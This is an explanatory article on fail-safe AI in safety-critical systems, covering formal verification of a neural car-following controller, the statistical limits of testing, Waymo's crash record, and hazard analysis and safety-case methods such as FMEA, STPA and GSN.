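# Fail-safe AI in safety-critical systems: the strength and the cost of formally supported safety arguments

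## Fail-safe AI and the argument that a system is safe

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include car brakes, insulin pumps and the computers that keep aircraft from colliding. Engineers try to make such systems fail-safe, so that a failure leads to a condition that harms nobody. For example, a fail-safe railway signal drops to "stop" when its cable breaks. Fail-safe AI extends this aim to systems with a learned component, usually a neural network. The network will sometimes err, and when it does, the system as a whole should stay in a safe state (a condition it can hold without danger) or return to one.

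Engineers can support the safety claims for some of these systems with mathematics. A safety argument is a reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mathematical support can make this argument stronger than one based on testing alone. However, the approach suits few functions and requires substantial computation and skilled labour.

### A network that keeps its distance

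A small and well-studied case is a neural network that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, trained such a network and used it to test a software tool for analysing neural networks. A radar measures the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. Every tenth of a second, the network uses these and a few other values to set its own car's acceleration. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The scenario begins with the cars 59 to 62 metres apart. The driver in front suddenly brakes, and the gap must meet this requirement for the next five seconds.

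The network computes its output with simple arithmetic. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes a version of the problem in which the network takes five numbers: the gap between the two cars, the differences in their speed and acceleration, the speed the driver has set, and the time gap to keep. These go to a layer of 20 units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a stored number (a weight), adds the products and one more stored number, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. Four more layers of 20 neurons do the same with the previous layer's outputs, and a final sum gives the acceleration. The network has 1,821 stored numbers in total.

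A training procedure, not an engineer, set those numbers by adjusting them little by little until the outputs came close to the desired ones. Reading the code therefore does not help, because it is the same short loop of multiplications and additions whether the network follows cars well or drives into them. Reading the weights helps little more. Each of the 100 neurons passes on either its sum or zero, so there are up to 2^100 (about 10^30) on-off patterns, and each pattern that occurs has its own formula for the acceleration.

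This network is also tiny. According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), AI models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) concludes that engineers therefore cannot directly apply the analytical methods they developed for systems whose workings they can inspect. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that older safety engineering also relied on a human who could take over, behaviour that repeats exactly under test, and a well-defined setting. An automatic emergency brake cannot rely on a human to take over because it must act faster than any driver could.

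### Failing safely and carrying on

Engineers have used "fail-safe" loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it and related terms for cars. A system is fail-safe, for a given combination of faults, if it stops doing its job and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system continues at full performance despite the faults, and a fail-degraded one continues at reduced performance, like an engine in limp-home mode. "Safe" here means free of unreasonable risk, not free of all risk. The car in the example would be fail-safe if it pulled off the road and stopped when its network went wrong, and fail-operational if a second controller took over and kept following as before.

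A system is fail-safe only with respect to stated faults. Stolte and colleagues point out that a single combination of faults the designers did not cover invalidates the fail-safe label for the whole system. Stopping is not automatically safe either. A vehicle that cannot finish its trip reaches what the road-vehicle standards call a "minimal risk condition", which may still carry more risk than society accepts, for instance if the car has stopped in a motorway lane. Engineers still use this distinction between minimal and acceptable risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), for example, adopts it along with the definitions.

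The scheme fits neural networks imperfectly, though. It assumes that the designers have specified the system adequately and fully accounted for its technical limits, so that most remaining failures come from broken parts. A network may accelerate when it should brake even though no part is broken, because its training produced that behavior. "Failure" therefore has to include wrong outputs from an intact network, and the system needs a way to catch them without a fault signal.

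### Fail-safe AI as one of five approaches

The treatment of fail-safe AI as a separate approach comes from the literature review *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (2022). Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues searched five databases on 26 August 2022 for peer-reviewed publications connecting AI with safety, and had 5,090 references after removing duplicates. They selected 329 that seemed, from their titles, abstracts and keywords, to deal with the safety assurance of AI-based systems. They read these in full, graded each from 0 to 6, and rated the 144 with a grade of 4 or more as highly relevant.

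In this literature they found five approaches:

- testing the AI as a black box, by its inputs and outputs alone;
- confining it within a safety envelope;
- making the AI fail-safe;
- using AI whose reasoning people can follow, and inspecting its internals;
- running a safety process over the system's whole life, from requirements to retirement.

A safety envelope is a fixed limit that conventional software places on the AI's output. In the car, it might be a rule that replaces the network's command with full braking whenever the gap drops below a set distance. Safety then depends very little on the network, and engineers can justify the rule with the methods they have always used. However, a good limit is hard to define, and a crude one removes much of the network's benefit.

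Fail-safe AI builds more of the safety into the AI component itself. Some designers shape the network's training, or analyse the finished network, to keep it within a set of safe states. Others add a guard, a simple, analysed component that checks the network's actions at runtime, and a trusted fallback controller that takes over when the guard rejects an action. Fail-safe AI and envelopes are not clearly separate categories, and Silva Neto and colleagues concede that designs with a conventional fallback share the envelope's limitations.

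The group is also more mixed than its name suggests. Only the designs with a fallback fail safely in the sense of Stolte and colleagues. A network that provably never leaves the safe states is better described as designed not to fail, although some engineers call that "fail-safe" too. The designs belong together because they are supported by the same kind of evidence.

Silva Neto and colleagues saw the main advantage of fail-safe AI in the soundness of its safety arguments, which formal or semi-formal analyses typically support. However, they found that the computational demands are high even for simple networks with few inputs. They also objected that simplified analyses can make a system so cautious that the AI's benefits no longer justify its complexity, and that the field had not agreed on any standard designs. Their literature search was broad and repeatable, but the grades are their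 own judgement, and most of the case studies on fail-safe AI ran only in simulation.

The complaint about cost needs updating. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) certified a benchmark version of the car-following problem in half a second, while four other tools took 10 to 111 seconds. Their method certified six of the eight benchmark problems in which the system meets its requirement. It was inconclusive on a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables and on a spacecraft docking problem with only four, and Akinwande et al. still call scalability "the central obstacle".

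Over-caution also remains a problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies safety monitors to vision-based aircraft landing, found that with individual monitors the system was available too little of the time for safety-critical use. Designs are also still changing. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes a new arrangement of guard and fallback that lets the trusted part use unverified information under strict conditions.

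### Kinds of support, and two meanings of "sound"

Empirical support comes from testing the system. For the car, one could simulate the braking scenario from a thousand random starting points and count how often the gap gets too small. Testing needs only inputs and outputs, so it works for nearly any system, whereas a proof needs information about the internals, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) explains. But a thousand safe runs are only a sample, so they can't rule out a failure from an untested starting point.

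Semi-formal analysis uses a fixed method or notation to guide human judgement, but it does not amount to proof. For example, a team might go through a car part by part and write down what would happen if each one failed. If the radar overestimated the gap to the vehicle ahead, they would ask what would protect the passengers. The method makes omissions easier to spot, but the answers still depend on the team's judgement.

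Formal analysis uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computation to show that a model of the system meets a precisely stated requirement. Tran and colleagues' tool does this by computing with whole sets of states. It starts from all the permitted positions and speeds, works out every acceleration the network could produce for them, then every state the cars could be in a tenth of a second later, and repeats this 50 times. The result is the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can enter from those starting states. Because the network controls the car's acceleration and the car's movement changes the network's next inputs, the analysis has to treat the two together, as a closed loop.

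Exact reachable sets quickly become hard to compute, so the usual approach is to compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly others. If every state in this set maintains the required gap, so does the modelled car. If some states do not, the result is inconclusive, because the car may never enter those states.

Specialists call an analysis sound if it never declares an unsafe case safe, and complete if it always reaches a yes or no answer, given enough time. Analysis by over-approximation is sound but generally not complete. In logic, a sound argument is one whose premises are true and whose conclusion follows from them. The two meanings are easy to confuse, especially when fail-safe arguments are praised for their "soundness". A sound analysis gives a guarantee about a model, which is not enough to support the argument that the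 real car is safe.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument for a fail-safe system with formal support runs as follows.

1. The engineers have found the hazards, the ways in which the system could come to harm people.
2. Meeting the requirement prevents those hazards.
3. Analysis shows that the modelled system, with any fallback, meets the requirement.
4. The deployed system and its surroundings fit the model.

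Conclusion: the deployed system is acceptably safe in its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds for which its makers claim safety.

The conclusion follows from the four premises. If the real car does only what the model allows, the result of the analysis also holds for the car, so the car meets the requirement. Meeting the requirement prevents the listed hazards, and the list omits no serious hazard. But a formal proof settles only premise 3, so even a perfect proof can leave much of the doubt in place. To use invented figures, if an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the other three premises and the proof makes premise 3 certain, confidence that all four hold can still be as low as 85 per cent. If confidence in premise 3 were also 95 per cent, it could be as low as 80 per cent.

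The obvious hazard for the car is hitting the one in front. A network that brakes hard for no reason creates a second hazard, because the car behind may not stop in time. An analysis of only the gap to the car in front would miss this. Rueß and Burton make a similar point about automatic emergency braking, which is meant to prevent accidents but can cause severe harm when it triggers wrongly.

Then there is the choice of requirement. The rule of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds does exclude a collision with the car ahead, since the gap can never drop below 10 metres. For the same task, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a different condition, that the gap must always leave room for an emergency brake:

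gap ≥ v² / 2B

Here v is the difference in speed between the cars and B is the rate at which full braking reduces that difference. If v is 10 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 10 metres. The other rule gives 52 metres for a car travelling at 30 metres per second. A network can therefore break the stricter rule when the car is nowhere near a crash, and an analysis result of "unsafe" means only that the requirement fails. The dangerous error is the opposite one, in which a system meets its requirement but may still do harm because the requirement omits something its writers intended. Rueß and Burton call this discrepancy a semantic gap and attribute it partly to surroundings too complex to specify in full.

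The results of Tran and colleagues bear on the last two premises. They first modelled the cars without friction. Their analysis proved that the network keeps the required gap if the car ahead starts at 27 to 30 metres per second, and found violations at lower speeds. They then added a very small friction term to the model, and the same network broke the requirement in every speed range they examined, including those the analysis had proved safe. The earlier proof was correct, but it covered only cars without friction, and the network had been trained on that same frictionless model. Real driving also involves slopes, rain and worn tyres, which neither model includes.

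## How far testing can support a safety claim

Unlike the proofs in the car-following example, a road test uses the real car, friction included, so nobody has to ask whether a model left something out. But dangerous failures of a well-built system are rare, so seeing none is weak evidence of safety until the test has run for a very long time.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and that each failure is independent of the others. The probability of n hours without any failure is then

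P = e^(−λn)

where e is about 2.718. If λ were 3/n, this probability would be e^(−3), just under 5 per cent, and for a higher λ it would be lower still. A test of n hours would therefore expose a system that bad at least 95 times in 100. An engineer who has watched n hours pass without a failure can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n.

For a claim of no more than one failure in 10^8 (100 million) hours, setting 3/n equal to 10^−8 gives n = 3 × 10^8 hours, or about 34,000 years on one unit running day and night. A thousand units would need 34 years if none of them failed. With a single failure, reaching the same confidence would take about 4.7 × 10^8 hours, or 54,000 years on one unit.

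Such targets are less excessive than they look. The figure most often quoted for airliners is even stricter, at fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

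The rule applies to separate runs as well as to hours. A thousand simulated runs of the car-following scenario without a failure would put the chance of failure below 0.3 per cent per braking event. If a fleet had 10,000 such events a day (an invented figure), that bound would allow up to 30 daily failures.

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that failures occur at random because the surroundings supply inputs unpredictably. A bound on the failure rate derived from testing therefore holds only if each kind of input appears in the test as often as it would in service, so a test on dry, empty roads supports a claim only about those conditions.

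### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with one chance in 10^9 of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of 10^10 hours. Testing until one failure occurred would take 1.1 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and budgets at the time rarely allowed more than ten copies.

Removing bugs makes a program more reliable, but further improvements take increasingly long to achieve. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in a command and control system. Early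 on, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure achieved, and by the end it was 70 times. This happens because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Redundancy can let engineers support a stronger safety claim through testing, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million executions, a rate engineers can test for, independence implies that two of them will fail together only about three times in 10^12. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli discuss, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict, because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases.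 Feasible tests also cannot rule out rarer coincidences. Suppose each version fails once in 10^5 hours and pairs fail together once in 10^7 hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. The same problem affects designs that take a vote among several neural networks, particularly if the networks learned from similar data.

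Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion by Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Suppose an observer starts without strong beliefs about a system and sees no failures during a test. The observer can then give a 50 per cent probability that the system will run without failure for as long again, but a 95 per cent probability for only a nineteenth of that time. A 50 per cent probability of 10^9 failure-free hours therefore requires 10^9 hours of failure-free testing. Observers who want to test for less time must already have strong beliefs about the system's reliability. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000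 hours and wants a 50 per cent probability of a million more must expect close to a million failure-free hours before the test begins.

A bridge that holds twice its normal load will very likely hold its normal load, so bridge builders can use an overload test to support a safety claim. Software has no comparable test, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

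### How many miles a car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

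No real fleet will have a perfect record, and the mileage needed grows quickly once some failures occur. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate at the human rate. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for deaths and more common events, all at 95 per cent confidence. The last row also allows a 20 per cent chance of missing a real improvement.

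| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone, so about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This works if driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car that avoided small scrapes but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian would pass Bishop's test and still kill more people than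 human drivers do.

### Simulation aimed at rare failures

Developers can also test in simulation, where they can run time faster and make dangerous situations happen more often. The extra speed weakens one of Butler and Finelli's 1993 arguments. They accepted that testing faster than real time could work for very slow systems. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. They ruled it out for flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. But copies of a simulator are now cheap, and 10,000 of them, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 × 10^8 simulated hours in 300 hours.

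Rare-event simulation also reduces the number of runs. Suppose that the car in front brakes at full force on a wet road in one of every 100,000 following episodes. Almost no runs of a random simulation would include such a stop, so engineers can simulate only these stops. If 20 runs in 1,000 end in a crash, they multiply 2 per cent by 1/100,000 and estimate one crash from this cause in 5 million episodes. Importance sampling, a more general technique, draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then weights each result by its real probability divided by its probability in the test.

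The calculation's figure of one in 100,000 has to come from real driving, and any error in it carries over into the answer. The total also leaves out crashes from causes that nobody simulated. The simulator is itself a model, open to the same doubt as the model behind a proof. A very small friction term was enough to overturn Tran and colleagues' result, and leaving out such a term could just as easily make the results of a billion simulated hours misleading. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as a supplement to road tests, but they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

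### Adding what engineers already believe

The 3/n bound depends only on a system's hours of service. A researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues calls this unrealistic in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. The researcher's reason is that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. It is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

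Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an expert to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few could honestly do. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only a partial belief, and the calculation assumes the least favourable full set of beliefs that fits it. An early paper on this approach, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), starts from the view that some uncertainty about any safety claim is inevitable, so expert judgement will still be needed.

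Let θ be the expert's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value ε. The claim to support is that the rate is no higher than p, which is less demanding than ε. In the least favourable case, a good system has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above p, because a system only slightly worse than claimed is the hardest to expose. After n hours without failure, the odds that the claim is true are

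θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 10^−9 per hour and wants to claim 10^−8. A million hours without failure raises confidence in the claim from 90 to only 90.1 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes 83 million hours, a little over a quarter of what the 3/n bound requires. If the expert is only 50 per cent sure at the start, reaching 95 per cent takes 327 million hours, which is more than the bound requires. Prior evidence therefore saves a great deal of testing only when the expert is already confident before the test. The mailing-list post similarly concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it.

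A developer's good record is weak justification for the 90 per cent figure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that a method has succeeded in all n past projects should expect it to succeed in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90 per cent, but each success means reaching a failure rate that is hard to measure. For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, want testing backed by a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. A proof about the network could also justify the figure, where one is possible.

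### What a driverless fleet has shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles. Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for comparable human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95 per cent.

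The comparison is careful. Waymo takes the human figures from police records and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out motorways, and gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and includes injuries to people outside its cars. Because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust for time of day because it lacks the data. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so doing better than that average does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new vehicle.

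An outside check supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, cleaned up the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin the crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

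The evidence is strong for injury crashes. The percentages imply about 183 where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a gap too large for luck to explain. Serious crashes are fewer, roughly 3 against 58, but the difference is still clear. The evidence is weaker in the smaller samples. In Atlanta the cars had no serious crashes, a reduction of 100 per cent, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

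Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used would imply about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the cars were probably no worse than that national average, which includes motorways. The data also bear on Bishop's shortcut. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent, so the mix of crashes changed. It appears to have changed for the better, since serious crashes fell more than injury crashes overall, but a crash count alone could not have shown that.

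None of this evidence comes near demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10^8 hours. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours, and driving that long without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10^−7 per hour. Fleet data can show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers because human drivers injure people so often. An aircraft control system has to meet a much stricter benchmark, and its makers cannot wait for accident data from service to show that it is safe.

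### When the software or the road changes

Waymo's total mileage covers many versions of its software, which the company pools because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. The pooled figure describes the programme's record and does not directly measure the safety of the version now on the road. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

A repair may also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They add that operation alone can give confidence in the changed version only if it runs for a long time. Earlier driving still supports confidence in the new version if engineers have good reason to think the change was harmless. But if they are 99 per cent sure of that, no amount of earlier driving can make a cautious assessor more than 99 per cent sure of the new version.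 Such reasons are harder to find for a neural network than for a repair to one line of code, because retraining can shift many weights at once and alter responses the developer did not mean to change.

A new environment weakens the evidence in a similar way. A failure rate applies to a system in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Waymo's cities get little or no snow, so its record provides almost no evidence about icy roads. The reduction in injury crashes varies even among those cities, from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

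A large fleet can rebuild some of this evidence quickly. Waymo (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the cars were adding about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new software version that injured people as often as human drivers do would be in about 15 injury crashes in its first week, compared with two or three at Waymo's past rate. But covering 275 million miles without a death would take the whole fleet about 16 months, and every software change in that time would raise doubt about whether the earlier miles still counted as evidence.

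## Hazard analysis and structured safety cases

Engineers have to work out how a system could hurt people before they can test or prove anything useful. The first premise of the safety argument is that they have found the hazards, and no computation can settle whether that is true.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report no accident of a modern aircraft caused by a failure to check software against its safety requirements, although the industry does this checking mainly by code review and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures that have occurred to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, sometimes because the hazard analysis was itself at fault. Their example is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Software pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings,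 and the engineers had not dealt with the danger of that sensor failing. Proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes. Checking may be less reliable for neural networks, since reviewers can read conventional code but learn little from a network's weights.

### Working up from the parts and down from the accident

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's individual parts. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes it in four stages. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, trace the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by combining probability with severity, and act on the worst. In the car-following example, the radar might freeze and keep sending its last reading. The network would receive a steady gap and hold the car's speed while the car ahead braked.

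Many teams score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. If the frozen radar scored 9, 3 and 8, the product would be 216, and the team might add a check that rejects readings that never change. The scores are judgements, and multiplying them can mislead. A potentially fatal failure scored 9, 2 and 2 gets 36 and ranks below a nuisance scored 3, 4 and 4, which gets 48.

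The network is harder to enter in such a worksheet. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* describes an older scheme that classifies failures as partial or complete and as sudden or gradual. A network that brakes correctly for nearly every input and accelerates for a few fits none of these categories well. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) instead lists the types of error a pedestrian recogniser can make, the weaknesses in the trained model that cause them, and countermeasures for design and operation. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, from the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies the method to the steps engineers follow to build a network. For the car, one entry might be that the training data contain too few hard stops.

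In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident, such as hitting the car ahead, and work down through its causes, joining them with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where several must coincide. Suppose the car also has a separate emergency brake. A collision then requires the network to brake too little and the emergency brake to stay off. If these happen in one of 10,000 and one of 1,000 braking events (invented figures), multiplying gives one collision in 10 million events. But if both systems rely on the same radar, and it fails once in 100,000 events, the collision rate is about one in 99,000, roughly a hundred times higher. A careful tree therefore includes radar failure under both branches.

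Service records can give failure rates for radars but not for a newly trained network, so the network's figure needs a different source. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) addresses this in a fault tree for an aircraft emergency braking system in which a learned component detects signs. The tree separates poor performance by that component, which covers both false alarms and missed signs, from random hardware faults. It builds on an earlier assessment that had wrongly equated one malfunction of the alert with a complete loss of it. Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to the performance the network must reach. In the car example, without the shared radar, a limit of one collision in 10 million events would allow the network one error in 10,000.

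### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Both methods are best suited to failures in which something breaks. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that all work as specified. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, looks for these interactions by treating safety as a control problem. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. In the car, the driver sets the speed, the network commands the engine and brakes, and the radar reports the result. The analysts then look for circumstances that would make each command unsafe, as shown here for the command to brake.

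| How the command becomes unsafe | Example in the car |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The car ahead brakes and the network does not |
| It comes when it does harm | The network brakes hard for a roadside metal sign with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early or too late | Braking starts a second after the gap begins to close |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The network releases the brakes while the car ahead is still slowing |

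Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise. On a bend, for example, the radar might lose the vehicle directly ahead and detect one farther away. It measures the distance correctly and the network responds correctly to that measurement, but the car speeds up towards the nearer vehicle. An FMEA that lists only broken parts could easily miss this.

There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards that had been overlooked. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Analysts also combine STPA with other methods. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, analysed an automated lane-centring system using a functional FMEA, STPA and a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through prompts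 such as "more", "less" and "late". NHTSA's analysis produced 5 safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

Such counts don't show how many hazards remain unidentified, but comparing two teams' lists gives a rough estimate. If each team finds 20 hazards and 16 appear on both lists, each team found 80 per cent of the other's hazards. This suggests that each found about 80 per cent of all the hazards, so there are about 25 in total, one of them on neither list. The estimate assumes that the teams overlook different hazards, but engineers with the same training often miss the same ones.

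Engineers can also list a hazard without knowing how to control it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), which covers driving perception, includes the hazard that a network fails to detect objects in unseen conditions and causes a collision. The matching safety goal is to ensure reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". This goal does little more than restate the hazard, and an engineer could not test or prove that a system meets it without deciding which scenarios count and how reliable detection must be.

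### How the number of cases grows

Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*, adapted FMEA to learned perception. According to Silva Neto and colleagues, they looked for failures from four sources:

- the network's categories may not match the real world;
- the network may be uncertain;
- an attacker may alter the input to fool it;
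- the designers may have traded safety against another aim, such as performance.

They applied this to a car that stays in its lane but changes lanes if something blocks the way and no vehicle is close by in the next lane. The analysis identified and assessed failure modes specific to AI, including attacks. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) also reports that the method found failure modes and risk levels in perception models.

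The analysis took a lot of work because the number of cases multiplies. If a network sorts each object into one of, say, ten classes, a single object can be misclassified in 90 ways. Two objects allow 9,900 combinations with at least one error, and three allow 999,000. Speed, weather and the car's intended manoeuvre add further cases. Salay and colleagues concluded that the analysis needs ways to reduce this complexity. Engineers could merge cases, for instance by ignoring confusion between cars and vans if the driving software treats them alike, but each merger is a judgement that may hide a hazard. The car-following network doesn't classify objects, so it would need a much smaller analysis.

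### Setting out the argument

A safety case explains why a system is safe, which a hazard list alone does not do. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) cites a typical safety case for an air traffic control system that runs to over 500 pages and refers to 400 other documents. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to make such arguments easier to follow. A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top. Strategies explain how each claim breaks down into smaller ones, and the lowest claims point to evidence. Side boxes hold the context and assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

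A small safety case for the car might read as follows.

- Claim 1: The car-following function is acceptably safe. Context: dry motorways, behind cars travelling at 97 to 108 km/h.
- Strategy: Show that the design controls each hazard. Assumption: the hazard analysis missed nothing serious.
  - Claim 2: The car will not hit the car ahead.
    - Claim 2.1: Keeping the required gap prevents a collision. Evidence: a braking calculation.
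    - Claim 2.2: The modelled car keeps that gap. Evidence: a reachability proof.
    - Claim 2.3: The real car behaves like the model. Evidence: measurements on a test track.
  - Claim 3: The car will not brake hard without cause. Evidence: simulated drives with a clear road ahead.

This layout makes weak points easy to find. Tran and colleagues' proof would support claim 2.2, but their result with friction would count against claim 2.3. The whole first premise is a single assumption with no supporting evidence. The engineers could turn it into a claim and support it with their FMEA worksheets and an outside review. That would show how carefully they had looked, but not that they had found everything.

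*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), also at York, supplies a method and ready-made GSN patterns for working out the part of the tree about the network in more detail. The method has six stages. Engineers define the network's role and the safety requirements it inherits from the whole car. They turn these into requirements on the network itself, such as how much radar noise it must tolerate. They show that the training data suit those requirements, for instance by including enough hard stops. They then explain how they designed and trained the network, verify the finished network with tests or formal analysis, and check that it still behaves safely once installed in the car. Each stage yields evidence and a piece of the argument. But AMLAS starts from the system's hazards and safety requirements, so a hazard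 missed at that level may never reach the network's requirements.

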